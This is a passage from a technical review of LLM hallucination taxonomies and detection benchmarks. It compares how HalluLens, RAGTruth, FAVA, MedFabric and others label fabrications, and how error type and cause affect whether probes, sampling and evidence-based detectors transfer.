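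Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, go further and define hallucination partly by training data. They call a hallucination extrinsic if it is inconsistent with the training data and intrinsic if it is inconsistent with the user's input. A false answer that agrees with the training data is a factual error but not a hallucination. For example, a model trained on data up to 2023 may answer that the latest Summer Olympics took place in Tokyo. That answer has been wrong since the 2024 Paris games, but it matches the training data.

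Their main reason is that the two problems need different remedies. Access to newer documents fixes the answer about the Olympics, while teaching a model to decline when it is unsure reduces hallucinations without adding any knowledge. This seems right for developers, but the distinction matters much less to users, who get a wrong answer either way. The definition is also hard to apply, and Bang and colleagues approximate it by taking questions from Wikipedia, which most large models have probably seen.

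The new definitions change the meaning of older terms. An added detail that the source doesn't mention, such as the 1797 date for *Pride and Prejudice* in the first section, is extrinsic under the older usage but intrinsic under HalluLens, because the input doesn't support it. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) follows the new usage and treats RAGTruth, including its baseless information, as a test of intrinsic hallucination.

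One HalluLens task comes close to fabrication in the ordinary sense. Its questions are about things that don't exist, and a model fails if it answers as though they do. Some names recombine parts of real ones, such as the animal "Penapis lusitanica". Language models invented others, such as the printer brand "JetPrintIMIO". GPT-4o failed on 66% of the recombined names but only 19% of the model-invented ones. Mistral-7B, a much smaller model, failed on 95% and 78%. Newer models may do better, since all the models tested date from 2024 or earlier.

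In this task, the user introduces the nonexistent thing and the model only adds details. Every good answer is a refusal or an expression of doubt, so a detector trained on these answers could score very well just by recognising refusals and doubt. Recognising these would not help it detect an invented trial in an answer about penicillin.

### Six sentences under five schemes

Suppose a model has a short article about the RECOVERY trial. The article reports that dexamethasone cut deaths by a third among ventilated patients but doesn't mention other drugs, other trials or the people involved. The model's training data include the full trial report, biographies of famous doctors and some posts that promote hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug that did not help Covid-19 patients in RECOVERY.

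The table shows how each scheme would probably classify six sentences. "Yes" means the sentence fits the scheme's nearest equivalent of fabrication: baseless information for RAGTruth, invented for FAVA, factual fabrication for the surveys, Type C for HALoGEN, and extrinsic hallucination for HalluLens, which has no narrower category. The RAGTruth column compares each sentence with the article, while the other columns treat it as an answer from memory.

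| Sentence | RAGTruth | FAVA | Surveys | HALoGEN | HalluLens | "Yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Dexamethasone halved deaths among ventilated patients." | No (conflict) | No (entity) | No (contradiction) | No (Type A) | Yes | 1 of 5 |
| "The DEXANORTH trial later confirmed the result." (no such trial) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 5 of 5 |
| "Most nurses on the wards expected the drug to fail." (no evidence either way) | Yes | No (unverifiable) | Yes | Yes | Yes | 4 of 5 |
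| "Researchers at Oxford led the trial." (true) | Yes | No error | No error | No error | No error | 1 of 5 |
| "Hydroxychloroquine cures Covid-19." | Yes | No (contradictory) | No (contradiction) | No (Types A and B) | Not a hallucination | 1 of 5 |
| "Alexander Fleming advised the trial's leaders." (he died in 1955) | Yes | No (entity) | No (contradiction) | No (Type A) | Yes | 2 of 5 |

The five schemes agree only on the invented trial. Perhaps most surprisingly, three of them don't classify the sentence about Fleming as fabrication. The model made up his involvement, but these schemes put the claim in another category because reliable information contradicts it.

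Some cells are debatable. For instance, an annotator might call the sentence about Fleming a contradictory sentence instead of an entity error. But no reasonable change would make the columns match, because RAGTruth's labels depend on whether the article supports a sentence, while FAVA's depend on whether the thing the sentence names exists.

### Scores belong to a detector and a benchmark together

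Belikova and Rykov compared the labels of many benchmarks and found that they only partly overlap. They group RAGTruth's baseless information, FAVA's invented and unverifiable errors, and similar categories from several other benchmarks as unsupported additions, but stress that the correspondences are many-to-many. RAGTruth's baseless information covers both of those FAVA types and some true statements, while FAVA's entity type can fall under two RAGTruth labels. Under RAGTruth, a wrong birth date for Messi is a conflict if the source gives his date of birth and baseless information if it doesn't.

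For this reason they treat a score as a property of a detector and a benchmark together, and write it as

*S*(*d*; *B*) = 𝔼[μ(ℓ̂, ℓ)], with ℓ̂ = Π(*d*(*x*, *y*, *E*)).

Here *d* is the detector and *B* is the benchmark. For each example, the detector takes the input *x*, the answer *y* and the available evidence *E*. Π converts the detector's output into the benchmark's format, for instance by applying a threshold, to give the prediction ℓ̂. The metric μ compares this prediction with the benchmark's label ℓ, and 𝔼 is the average over the benchmark's examples. (F1 isn't an average over examples, but it depends on the same things.) Apart from *d*, everything on the right-hand side comes from the benchmark or depends on it.

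The six sentences show how much a detector's score can depend on the labels alone. A detector that flags a sentence only if it names something that doesn't exist would flag the DEXANORTH sentence and pass the other five. Its F1 would be 1.0 against FAVA's invented category. Against RAGTruth's baseless information, its precision would be 1, but it would catch only one of the five sentences in that category, so its F1 would be 2 × 1 × 0.2 / 1.2 = 0.33. The survey category and HALoGEN's Type C both give 0.67, and HalluLens gives 0.40.

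These six sentences exaggerate the effect because they were chosen as cases where the classifications disagree. Still, a detector trained on FAVA's "invented" errors and tested on RAGTruth would lose some of its score even if it had learned its own category perfectly. A transfer experiment has to separate this loss from a real failure to recognise a new kind of error.

### One-word fabrications in MedFabric

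Kwok and colleagues, who argue that fabrications need separate training data, use yet another definition in their benchmark, MedFabric. They describe fabrication as generating fluent but factually incorrect statements. This would cover nearly every false sentence in the previous section, but the examples they built are much narrower.

They started from questions and correct answers in MedHallu. GPT-4o rewrote each correct answer in its own style, and then produced a second version with one factual error at the level of a word or phrase. The pipeline kept an altered version only if a language-model judge wrongly preferred it to the correct one. The result is 646 pairs of answers, most of them almost identical:

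| Edit | Example | Share of benchmark | Caught | RAGTruth and FAVA equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity or term | "inhibited by TNF-α" becomes "inhibited by IL-6" (both are signalling proteins) | 54.2% | 66.2% | Conflict; entity |
| Number or dose | A threshold on a heart scan changes from 60 to 50 units | 30.5% | 76.5% | Conflict; entity |
| Negation | Higher mortality "with" head injuries becomes "without" | 10.7% | 58.8% | Conflict; relation |
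| Direction | A "higher" rate of transfusions becomes "lower" | 2.6% | 82.4% | Conflict; relation |
| Added clause | A claim that the evidence doesn't contain | 2.0% | 66.7% | Baseless information; depends on the claim |

Apart from the added clauses, which make up 2% of the benchmark, most of these edits would count as conflicts in RAGTruth and contradictions in the survey schemes. Swapping TNF-α for IL-6 gives a real protein another protein's role, so it counts as a misattribution in MedHallu. HALoGEN's types hardly apply, because GPT-4o was given the correct answer and made the error on request.

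Kwok and colleagues' annotators didn't fully share their definition. Three people with biomedical training reviewed 120 pairs and, after rechecking 73 disputed ones, confirmed a factual error in 85.8% of the 120. Most of the rest were plausible claims that the evidence neither stated nor contradicted. Kwok and colleagues count these as hallucinations, but the annotators had not flagged them as errors. Added clauses are far too rare to account for all of these claims, so some of the word swaps must have produced them too.

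The catch rates come from a single detector that had access to evidence, tested on 545 of the altered answers. Kwok and colleagues conclude that negations are the hardest edits to catch and that changes of number or direction are the easiest. The rate for directional edits is very uncertain, because their 2.6% share is only 17 answers. The detector caught 14 of them (82.4%), which gives a 95% interval of about 64% to 100%. If the 545 answers had the same mix of edits as the whole benchmark, about 58 were negations, and the interval for their catch rate is roughly 46% to 71%. These data aren't enough to show that negations are harder to catch than entity swaps, but they do suggest that the detector caught altered numbers more often than either. Kwok and colleagues don't give a false-alarm rate for each type of edit, so the table shows only how the edits compare for this detector.

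The proposed explanation for the pattern is plausible. A detector can catch an altered dose by comparing it with the dose in the evidence. When "with" becomes "without", every medical term still matches the evidence, so the detector has to work out what the passage asserts about those terms. The size of the edit made no clear difference. The detector caught 73% of one-token changes and 60% of changes longer than ten tokens, but the correlation between length and detection was close to zero.

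### Easy in one benchmark and hard in another

In MedHallu, fabrication appeared to be the easiest type to detect, though this result is based on very few answers. In MedFabric, no detector had a macro F1 much above 0.60 without evidence. These results are compatible because "fabrication" refers to very different errors in the two benchmarks.

MedHallu's fabrications add invented research, and a judge can reject some claims, like the one about "quantum-guided" knee surgery, as implausible without looking anything up. MedFabric's edits are all plausible. An answer that names IL-6 reads just as well as one that names TNF-α, so a model that doesn't already know which is right needs a source. MedFabric also made its edits harder to detect by discarding any that failed to fool its judge, whereas MedHallu kept some answers that had fooled no model.

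The different definitions also weaken part of the case for poor transfer. The 0.5% share of fabrications that Kwok and colleagues cite depends on MedHallu's narrow definition. Under MedFabric's definition, many of MedHallu's "misinterpretations" would be fabrications too. For example, the reversed finding about nitric oxide is the same kind of error as MedFabric's change from "higher" to "lower" transfusion rates. Training on MedHallu therefore exposes a detector to many errors like MedFabric's, though they have a different label and appear in answers that differ much more from the correct ones. If the detector does badly on MedFabric's one-word edits, a lack of fabrications in its training data can't fully explain why.

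## What a detector must be able to see to catch each type

A detector can also fail because its input lacks the information that would reveal the error. More training on swaps like MedFabric's "IL-6" for "TNF-α" won't help a detector that has neither a source nor knowledge of immunology. The four bad answers about penicillin each call for different information:

| Type | What the detector must establish | Detectors with access to this | A check that the error passes |
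|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrication (the 2019 trial) | Whether the trial exists | Retrieval systems with a good index of trials | Does the answer sound plausible? |
| Misinterpretation (coughs and sneezes) | Whether the answer fits the question | Text judges and probes, if they also process the question | Is each statement true? |
| Incomplete information ("kills bacteria") | What the answer leaves out | Judges with a full reference answer or enough knowledge to write one | Does a source support the answer? |
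| Misattribution (the ribosomes) | What penicillin really does | Judges and entailment models with the right passage, or any detector built on a model that knows | Do the things it names exist? |

A detector needs less information to catch misinterpretation than any other type, since the question and the answer are enough. But a claim-by-claim fact check discards the question, so it would pass the true claim that strep throat spreads through coughs even if the user had asked about something else.

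An answer with incomplete information passes the usual entailment test, so a detector has to test the opposite direction by checking whether the answer implies everything a good answer would contain. Gold evidence helps only partly, because a passage may contain dozens of facts and the detector still has to work out which ones the question calls for.

Gold evidence is close to ideal for catching misattribution, because a passage on how penicillin works contradicts the claim that it acts on ribosomes. If a trial is invented, a passage will usually just not mention it, but the same passage won't mention most real trials either. Only a search of a nearly complete index can settle whether the trial exists.

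Probes and sampling methods use no outside evidence, so they can catch an error only if the model's activations or repeated answers differ from those it produces when it is correct.

### Which faults change a model's activations

Yeats, Buckheit and colleagues (2025), in *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?*, varied one fault at a time and measured how a model's activations changed. They gave Llama 3.1 8B questions about multiplication, the dates of historical events, and how often a word occurs in a list, each with a ready-made answer such as "The answer to 'What is 46 × 53?' is 2438." To create faults, they changed the number (incorrectness), inserted a word such as "probably" (low confidence), put a different question in the prompt (irrelevance), repeated the answer with conflicting numbers (incoherence), or cut the answer off early (incompleteness).

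They then computed three statistics, none of which needs training. For an answer with *m* tokens, let *H* be the matrix whose rows are the tokens' hidden states at one layer, and let λ₁, …, λₘ be the eigenvalues of *HH*ᵀ. The statistics are:

- Hidden score: (1/*m*) Σ log λᵢ, which is larger when the hidden states are more spread out.
- Matrix entropy: −Σ *q*ᵢ log *q*ᵢ, where *q*ᵢ is λᵢ divided by the sum of all the eigenvalues. It is larger when the spread is more even across directions.
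- Attention score: the average logarithm of the weight that each token gives to itself in the model's attention layers, which combine information from different tokens.

These are the AUROCs for the most severe version of each fault, with the three subjects mixed:

| Fault | Hidden score | Matrix entropy | Attention score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrectness | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Low confidence | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
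| Irrelevance | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| Incoherence | 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| Incompleteness | 0.83 | 0.39 | 0.83 |

The hidden and attention scores detect irrelevance, which here is a simple form of misinterpretation, very well. But nearly all incoherent answers score lower than correct ones, when they should score higher. Reversing the scores would catch the incoherent answers but miss the irrelevant ones, so a single threshold can't catch both.

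The results for incoherence and incompleteness may largely reflect length. Repetition makes an answer longer and cutting it off makes it shorter, and all three statistics move in opposite directions for these two faults. The "incomplete" answers here are sentences that stop before the number, whereas "Penicillin kills bacteria" is a complete sentence that leaves out information. The 0.83 is therefore little evidence about detecting incomplete information.

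The hidden score's AUROC for detecting wrong answers was 0.92 on multiplication, 0.69 on history and 0.53 on counting, but only 0.57 when the three subjects were mixed. Scores differed more between subjects than between right and wrong answers within a subject, so a correct history answer could easily score higher than a wrong multiplication answer.

Yeats and colleagues corrected for this by comparing each answer with altered versions of itself. They added −5, −2, −1, 1, 2 and 5 to the number, computed the statistic *f* for each version, and standardised the original value:

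*f*\* = (*f* − μ) / σ,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation over the altered versions. All the versions share a subject, so its effect largely cancels out. On the smallest errors, with the subjects mixed, the AUROC rose from about 0.55 to 0.96 for the hidden score and matrix entropy, and to 0.89 for the attention score. These figures are somewhat optimistic because they come from whichever layer worked best. The method also requires an answer with obvious alternatives, and it is much harder to say what "plus 2" would be for an explanation of how penicillin works.

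### Errors made without the knowledge and errors made despite it

The same error can have different causes. A model may name the wrong capital for a country because it never learned the right one, or it may have learned the right one and still answer wrongly.

Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, separated these cases for three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. They used short factual questions from two standard collections, TriviaQA and Natural Questions, and proceeded in two steps:

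1. They asked each question six times, once taking the model's most likely answer and five times sampling at random. If no answer matched the reference, they concluded that the model lacked the knowledge. If all six matched, they concluded that it had the knowledge. They set aside the 3% to 5% of questions in between.
2. They asked the questions from the "all six" group again with different text in front. Any wrong answer now counted as an error despite knowledge.

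The added text took four forms: instructions to be truthful, a persona such as a hesitant speaker, a story with typos about two students who only need to pass a test, and ordinary requests for help. The models got about 4% to 6% of the known TriviaQA questions wrong, and 7% to 14% of the known Natural Questions. Even harmless text could cause an error. For example, Llama correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but switched to the Arctic fox after an instruction to be "truthful and meticulously accurate".

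Simhi and colleagues checked the division between errors made despite knowledge and other errors by using steering, which adds a fixed vector to the model's activations to shift them from the average for wrong answers towards the average for correct ones. Steering supplies no facts, so it should help only if the model already has the knowledge. On TriviaQA, it corrected 13% to 21% of the errors made despite knowledge and 5% to 7% of the others. This supports the division at the group level, but steering can't confirm the label of any single answer because most errors in both groups stayed wrong.

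Their second axis is certainty, which they measured by the probability of the answer's first token, the gap between the two most likely first tokens, and semantic entropy. For each measure they chose the cut-off that best separated correct answers from errors. Depending on the model, dataset and measure, 9% to 43% of the errors the model made despite knowing the answer counted as certain. Methods that decline to answer when the model is uncertain worked well on average but much worse on these errors, while probes did only slightly worse on them.

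Simhi and colleagues also trained linear probes in one prompt setting to separate correct answers from errors the model made despite knowing the answer, then tested the probes in another setting. They came within 5 percentage points of probes trained on the target setting. Any two settings shared only 29% to 47% of their errors, so the probes probably learned more than which questions were difficult. This is good evidence that a detector can transfer when the prompt changes but the kind of error stays the same. It doesn't show that a probe trained on errors made despite knowledge would catch errors caused by missing knowledge.

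There is some reason to doubt that it would. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) compared two kinds of wrong completion in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* In "Barack Obama was born in the city of Chicago", the model follows a strong association between Obama and Chicago. In "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of Portland", the model has little information about the person and more or less guesses. To classify the errors, they blocked attention from the person's name and measured how much the model's predictions changed. They called an error associated if the change was larger than the average for correct answers, and unassociated otherwise.

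On Llama 3 8B, existing detectors had AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.93 for unassociated errors but only 0.48 to 0.69 for associated ones. Cheang and colleagues conclude that the activations mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something, and look much the same whether the result is true or false.

Part of the gap may come from how well known the subjects are. Among the least popular subjects, 94% of answers were unassociated errors and only 5% were correct, so a detector could do well just by recognising obscure names, which wouldn't help with a well-known subject like Obama. The text alone doesn't distinguish the two errors, because both completions give a real but incorrect city as the birthplace.

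### Errors that the model repeats

Sampling methods depend even more directly on how an error arises. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) targets "confabulations", which are wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes gave the correct mutation, KRAS G12C, and sometimes KRAS G12D. The paper excludes errors that a model makes consistently, for instance because it learned a common misconception.

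Semantic entropy can't detect those errors because it measures only how much the meaning varies across samples. Ten samples that all give the wrong answer, the ribosomes, have an entropy of 0, just like ten that all give the correct answer, the cell wall.

*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect on four open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. They sampled 15 answers to each question and called an error self-consistent if all of them had the same meaning as the model's most likely answer. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied, but 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent errors. The low scores were almost inevitable because they chose these errors for not varying, and no correct answer can have an entropy below 0.

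The result for probes is more informative, because they don't fail on self-consistent errors by definition. When trained and tested on the same dataset, they scored 0.86 to 0.96 on errors that varied and 0.75 to 0.86 on self-consistent ones. Adding a probe on a second model's activations raised the scores on self-consistent errors to 0.81 to 0.93. A second model helps because it often doesn't share the error. Llama 3.1 70B repeated the same mistake on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error.

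The blind spot for self-consistent errors may matter relatively more in larger models. Across nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, inconsistent errors became much rarer as size increased, but self-consistent errors stayed about as common or increased slightly. These models date from 2024, and the trend may not hold for newer ones.

### Errors that rephrasing corrects

*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) gives "confabulation" almost the opposite meaning, using it for a confident error that persists however the question is phrased. If any rephrasing yields the correct answer, the paper calls the error a "semantic illusion". The name comes from a classic psychology experiment that asked people how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. People tended to answer "two", although they knew that it was Noah who took them.

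Farquhar and colleagues would call the sotorasib error a confabulation, but Kim and colleagues would call it a semantic illusion, because the model sometimes answers correctly. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) follows the older usage and treats "fabrication" as another word for confabulation. In MedHallu's scheme, the error is closest to a misattribution, since KRAS G12D is a real mutation but the wrong target. So a paper that reports good detection of "confabulations" may be about any of several kinds of error.

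Kim and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B on short factual questions. For each question that a model got wrong, they tried up to 30 paraphrases, several instructions and five sampling settings, and then assigned one of three labels:

- Semantic illusion: at least one attempt was correct.
- Expressed uncertainty: no attempt was correct, and the model expressed doubt at least once.
- Confabulation: every attempt was wrong and confident.

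They did this twice, with and without an extra instruction that invited the model to say "I don't know" if uncertain. They also ran 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations, which received only the original question. The table gives the shares of each label and the average results for the seven methods based on uncertainty:

| | Semantic illusion | Confabulation | Expressed uncertainty |
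|---|---|---|---|
| **Without the invitation** | | | |
| Share of wrong answers | 62% | 36% | 2% |
| Errors missed | 36% | 34% | 23% |
| Flagged errors corrected | 30% | 4% | 0% |
| **With the invitation** | | | |
| Share of wrong answers | 64% | 4% | 32% |
| Errors missed | 36% | 50% | 31% |
| Flagged errors corrected | 30% | 2% | 0.4% |

Correction rates depend on the type of hallucination. The methods fixed about 30% of the semantic illusions they flagged but almost none of the confabulations. This gap is much larger than the differences between methods. Methods that supply external knowledge did better, but corrected only about 20% of confabulations.

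The evidence on detection is weaker. Without the invitation, the methods missed the two kinds of hallucination about equally often. With it, they missed half of the confabulations, but only 4% of wrong answers were labeled confabulations, and the miss rates of individual methods varied by more than 20 percentage points around the average.

The kind of signal a method uses also seems to matter. Methods based on the model's stated confidence were the best at detecting expressed uncertainty and the worst at detecting confabulations. Among the uncertainty-based methods, those that read internal states detected confabulations best. This fits Tan and colleagues' finding that probes detect repeated errors better than sampling does. Each of these groups contained only two to four methods.

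A correct answer to one rephrasing is also fairly weak evidence of knowledge. If a model made 30 independent guesses, each with a 2% chance of being right, the chance of at least one correct answer would be 1 − 0.98³⁰, or about 45%. Kim and colleagues treat the share of confabulations as an upper limit on how often the knowledge is inaccessible, but lucky guesses could make that limit too low. For the typical semantic illusion, 13% to 17% of the paraphrases led to the correct answer, more than most blind guessing would produce, though the rate was well below that for some questions.

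HACK's test is much stricter, because it requires six correct answers out of six. Kim and colleagues count knowledge as "accessible" even if the model answers only one phrasing in eight correctly, but such a model could easily fail all six attempts in HACK. The two studies therefore use quite different thresholds to separate missing knowledge from misused knowledge.

### Matching detectors to causes

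Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When the Wrong Key Wins*, went a step further and tried to explain which detector suits which cause. They describe a model's answer as a competition between "keys", meaning associations that the prompt activates:

*P*(answer | prompt) = Σₖ *P*(*k* | prompt) × *P*(answer | prompt, *k*).

In their main example, a prompt describes a musician who recorded for Warner Bros. Records but had no association with the act All-Stars, and asks whether this is Eric Clapton or Rod Stewart. The second clue rules out Clapton, but the model chooses him anyway, perhaps because it links Warner Bros. more strongly to him. Suppose the Warner Bros. key has a weight of 0.7 and always leads to Clapton, while the All-Stars key has a weight of 0.3 and always leads to Stewart. The model then favours Clapton by 0.7 to 0.3.

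Different parts of the formula can go wrong, which gives four causes of error:

- Knowledge deficit: even the right key leaves the model undecided. Tong and colleagues expect sampling and internal states to reveal this.
- Wrong knowledge: the right key leads firmly to a wrong answer. Only external evidence is likely to help.
- Context distraction: a wrong key outweighs the right one, as with Clapton.
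- Unstable inference: several keys have similar weights, so the answer varies. Sampling and internal states should work here too.

One detector for context distraction works by removing keywords. It neutralises each keyword in turn and measures how the model's preference shifts between its own answer and an alternative. It then removes an influential keyword and repeats the process, and a trained classifier turns the shifts into a score. Without "Warner Bros. Records", the model may switch to Stewart, which suggests that its original answer was wrong. If it had correctly chosen Stewart, removing "All-Stars" would tend to leave it with no clear preference.

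To assign a cause to each error, they first tested whether the model knew the relevant facts when asked about them separately. On ScientistQA, where the model must choose between two scientists, this test gives an average probability *p* for the correct facts. They classified errors with *p* below 0.25 as wrong knowledge and those with *p* from 0.25 to 0.75 as a deficit. When *p* was above 0.75, they repeated the original prompt six times and classified the error as distraction if five or six answers were wrong, or instability if two to four were. The other benchmarks needed different tests, so the percentages are only roughly comparable across benchmarks.

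The table gives the best AUROC in each family of detectors on Llama 3.1 8B:

| Benchmark | Most common causes | Keyword removal | Internal states | Sampling | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScientistQA, known facts only | Distraction 57%, instability 26% | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.93 |
| ScientistQA, all | Deficit 43%, distraction 35% | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | Wrong knowledge 48%, deficit 37% | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
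| GSM8K (school mathematics) | Distraction 47%, deficit 21% | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.56 |
| DROP (reading comprehension) | Distraction 57%, deficit 24% | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.60 |

The two ScientistQA rows fit the theory well. Where the model knows the facts, distraction is more common and keyword removal works better. The evidence-based detector performed best on both rows, but it had access to the scientists' full profiles.

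The other rows fit less well. Keyword removal scored highest on TriviaQA (0.95), where distraction accounts for only 11% of errors, and lowest on GSM8K, where distraction is the most common cause. Tong and colleagues suggest that errors in mathematics spread over several steps, so no single keyword is responsible. The TriviaQA result is harder to explain. The detector may benefit from comparing the answer with an alternative, but that comparison alone, without removing keywords, scored 0.76 on TriviaQA, so it could account for only part of the 0.95.

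Since the table compares whole benchmarks, it can't show how well a detector catches hallucinations from any one cause. The benchmarks also differ in subject, format and difficulty, any of which could change the ranking.

### One type can have several causes

None of the studies of causes classified its errors by type, and nearly all of them used short factual answers, which leave little room for invented trials or omissions. Matching these causes to the four types is therefore an inference. Fabrication may come from missing knowledge, since a model with no trial to cite has to invent one, and misattribution may come from a competing association, as with Obama and Chicago.

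The answer about ribosomes could have any of the four causes that Tong and colleagues describe. The model may never have learned how penicillin works, or it may have learned the wrong mechanism from a bad source. It may have learned the right one but still answer from a strong association between "antibiotic" and "ribosome", or it may give the right answer on some attempts and the wrong one on others. The wrong answer would read the same in all four cases, and a detector given a passage about how penicillin works could catch it in each. Sampling several answers would probably catch the inconsistency in the last case but miss a wrong mechanism learned from a bad source.

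Fabrications also differ in whether repeated sampling can detect them. Sampling can catch a model that invents a new trial each time. But if the model is repeating a false reference from its training data, as Ansari suspects happened with the nonexistent computer-vision paper, it may produce the same reference every time.

One cause can also lead to several types. A model that doesn't know how penicillin works might wrongly guess that it acts on ribosomes, fall back on "Penicillin kills bacteria", talk about how strep throat spreads, or invent a trial. If the model's activations mainly reflect the missing knowledge, a probe trained on the wrong guesses might also catch the invented trial, despite the different type. The same probe might miss a misattribution caused by a strong association, even though the wrong guesses are misattributions too. If a transfer experiment changes the type without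 controlling the cause, its results can't show whether the type or the cause made a detector fail.

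## How a change of type becomes a distribution shift

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a detector was trained on and the data it scores in use. A change in the type of hallucination can cause such a shift in at least three ways. Let *x* be the detector's input (the text of an answer or its activations), *t* the type of error, and *y* the label, with *y* = 1 for "hallucinated". *P*₁ is the distribution of the training data, and *P*₂ is the distribution of the data in use.

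- The mix of types changes: *P*₁(*t*) ≠ *P*₂(*t*). For example, one error in 200 is a fabrication in training, but most errors are fabrications in use.
- The features that mark an error change: *P*₁(*x* | *t*) ≠ *P*₂(*x* | *t*). In training, a fabrication might be an outlandish surgical trial, and in use a single swapped word.
- The meaning of the label changes: *P*₁(*y* | *x*) ≠ *P*₂(*y* | *x*). "Penicillin kills bacteria" is a hallucination in MedHallu, but annotators who mark only false statements would call it correct.

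When a type of hallucination that was absent from the training data appears, both the mix of types and the distribution of features change. Whether the detector catches the new type depends on how closely its features resemble those of the errors in the training data.

### A different mix of types

Suppose a detector catches 80% of other errors but only 20% of fabrications. (These two rates are invented for illustration.) If fabrications make up a share *f* of all errors, the detector's overall catch rate is

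0.8 × (1 − *f*) + 0.2 × *f* = 0.8 − 0.6*f*.

In MedHallu, only 0.5% of errors are fabrications (*f* = 0.005), so the detector catches 79.7% of all errors. It would still catch 79.6% if it missed every fabrication. An overall score on MedHallu therefore contains almost no information about how well a detector catches fabrications.

The mix of error types can be very different elsewhere. *CuraView* (Ye, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks hospital discharge summaries against the patient's records. On 25 summaries written by Meditron-7B, an open medical model, the system flagged 45 of 154 sentences and classified 38 of those (84.4%) as fabrications. With that share of fabrications, the hypothetical detector would catch only 29% of errors, even though its detection rate for each type is unchanged.

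The two samples come from different tasks, since MedHallu consists of short answers to research questions and Meditron-7B summarised hospital stays. Ye and colleagues trained their own detector on discharge summaries, which allow a closer comparison. A language model had rewritten sentences in these summaries to contain errors, and only 188 of about 4,042 errors (4.7%) were invented facts. The hypothetical detector would catch 77% of those errors. So the drop to 29% doesn't depend on the change of task, though it may depend on the difference between errors made on request and errors made spontaneously.

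The 84.4% figure is open to doubt. With only 45 errors, sampling alone gives an uncertainty of about 11 percentage points either way. The detector also assigned the types itself, without a physician's review. It is supposed to label a claim an invented fact if the retrieved records neither support nor contradict it, so a true claim gets this label whenever the search misses the relevant record. In one such false alarm described by Ye and colleagues, a summary correctly stated that a patient had received intravenous fluids for dehydration, but the detector found no explicit record of the treatment and flagged the sentence as unsupported.

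The detector also had trouble with this type on test data where the errors were known. Its F1 was 0.111 for invented facts, the lowest of seven types, but 0.823 for errors of any type. It is apparently much better at finding errors than at classifying them, and the 84.4% figure depends on its classifications. Fabrications may well be common in Meditron-7B's summaries, but their true share of the errors could be much lower than 84.4%. Even if it were 50%, the hypothetical detector would catch only half of the errors.

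AUROC averages over types in the same way as the catch rate, provided that the correct answers stay the same:

AUROC = Σₜ πₜ × AUROCₜ,

where πₜ is the share of type *t* among the errors. This means that anyone with separate results for each type can work out the score for a new mix without running another experiment. If the new score matches the calculation, the detector hasn't failed to transfer. It was already weak on fabrications, and the old mix hid this.

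### Different features

The 20% catch rate for fabrications is an input to the mix formula. Geometry shows how a linear probe could have a rate that low.

Suppose the activations of correct answers scatter around a mean μ. Errors of type A scatter around μ + δ_A, and errors of type B around μ + δ_B. Assume also that the scatter follows a normal distribution with the same standard deviation σ in every direction and for every group, so that each group forms a spherical cloud. The best linear probe for type A then has a weight vector that points along δ_A. Its AUROC on type B follows in three steps:

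1. The probe's score measures how far an answer lies along δ_A. On average, type B errors lie |δ_B| cos θ further along than correct answers, where θ is the angle between δ_A and δ_B.
2. Take one type B error and one correct answer at random. Both scores vary with standard deviation σ, so the difference between them varies with standard deviation √2 σ.
3. The AUROC is the probability that this difference is positive. With *d* = |δ_B| / σ for the separation between type B errors and correct answers, this is

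AUROC = Φ(*d* cos θ / √2),

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *z*. For *d* = 1.4, the results are:

| cos θ | Angle | AUROC on type B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0° | 0.84 |
| 0.3 | 73° | 0.62 |
| 0.1 | 84° | 0.54 |
| 0 | 90° | 0.50 |
| −0.3 | 107° | 0.38 |

A probe trained on type B would score 0.84 in every row because the separation *d* is always the same, so the whole loss comes from the angle.

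The lower cosines are realistic. *Correctness Is a Direction* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) computed the direction from wrong to correct answers separately for different sets of questions. In Gemma-2-2B, the direction for school science questions had a cosine of 0.30 with the direction for TruthfulQA, a collection of questions that invite popular misconceptions. In Llama-3.1-8B, the cosine was between -0.10 and 0.10 for every pair of question sets.

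Their data can also be used to check the assumption of a normal distribution in steps 2 and 3. They scored 1,999 science answers along one direction in Qwen-2.5-1.5B. The average scores of correct and wrong answers differed by 0.034, and the standard deviation was about 0.048, so *d* was about 0.7. The formula then gives an AUROC of 0.691, and the measured value was 0.693. This checks only one direction, so it can't show whether the clouds are spherical.

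The invented catch rates of 80% and 20% are consistent with this explanation. If *d* is about 1.7 for both types and the threshold lets the probe wrongly flag 20% of correct answers, the probe catches 80% of type A errors. If the two directions are at right angles, it catches 20% of type B errors, the same rate at which it flags correct answers, so it provides no information about type B.

An AUROC below 0.5 requires a negative cosine, meaning the new errors shift the activations away from the side the probe has learned to flag. This could easily happen with omissions and fabrications. "Penicillin kills bacteria" contains less detail than a good answer, while the answer about a 2019 trial with 4,210 patients contains more. A probe that has learned from omissions to treat missing detail as a sign of error will rate the invented trial as less likely to be wrong than a correct answer.

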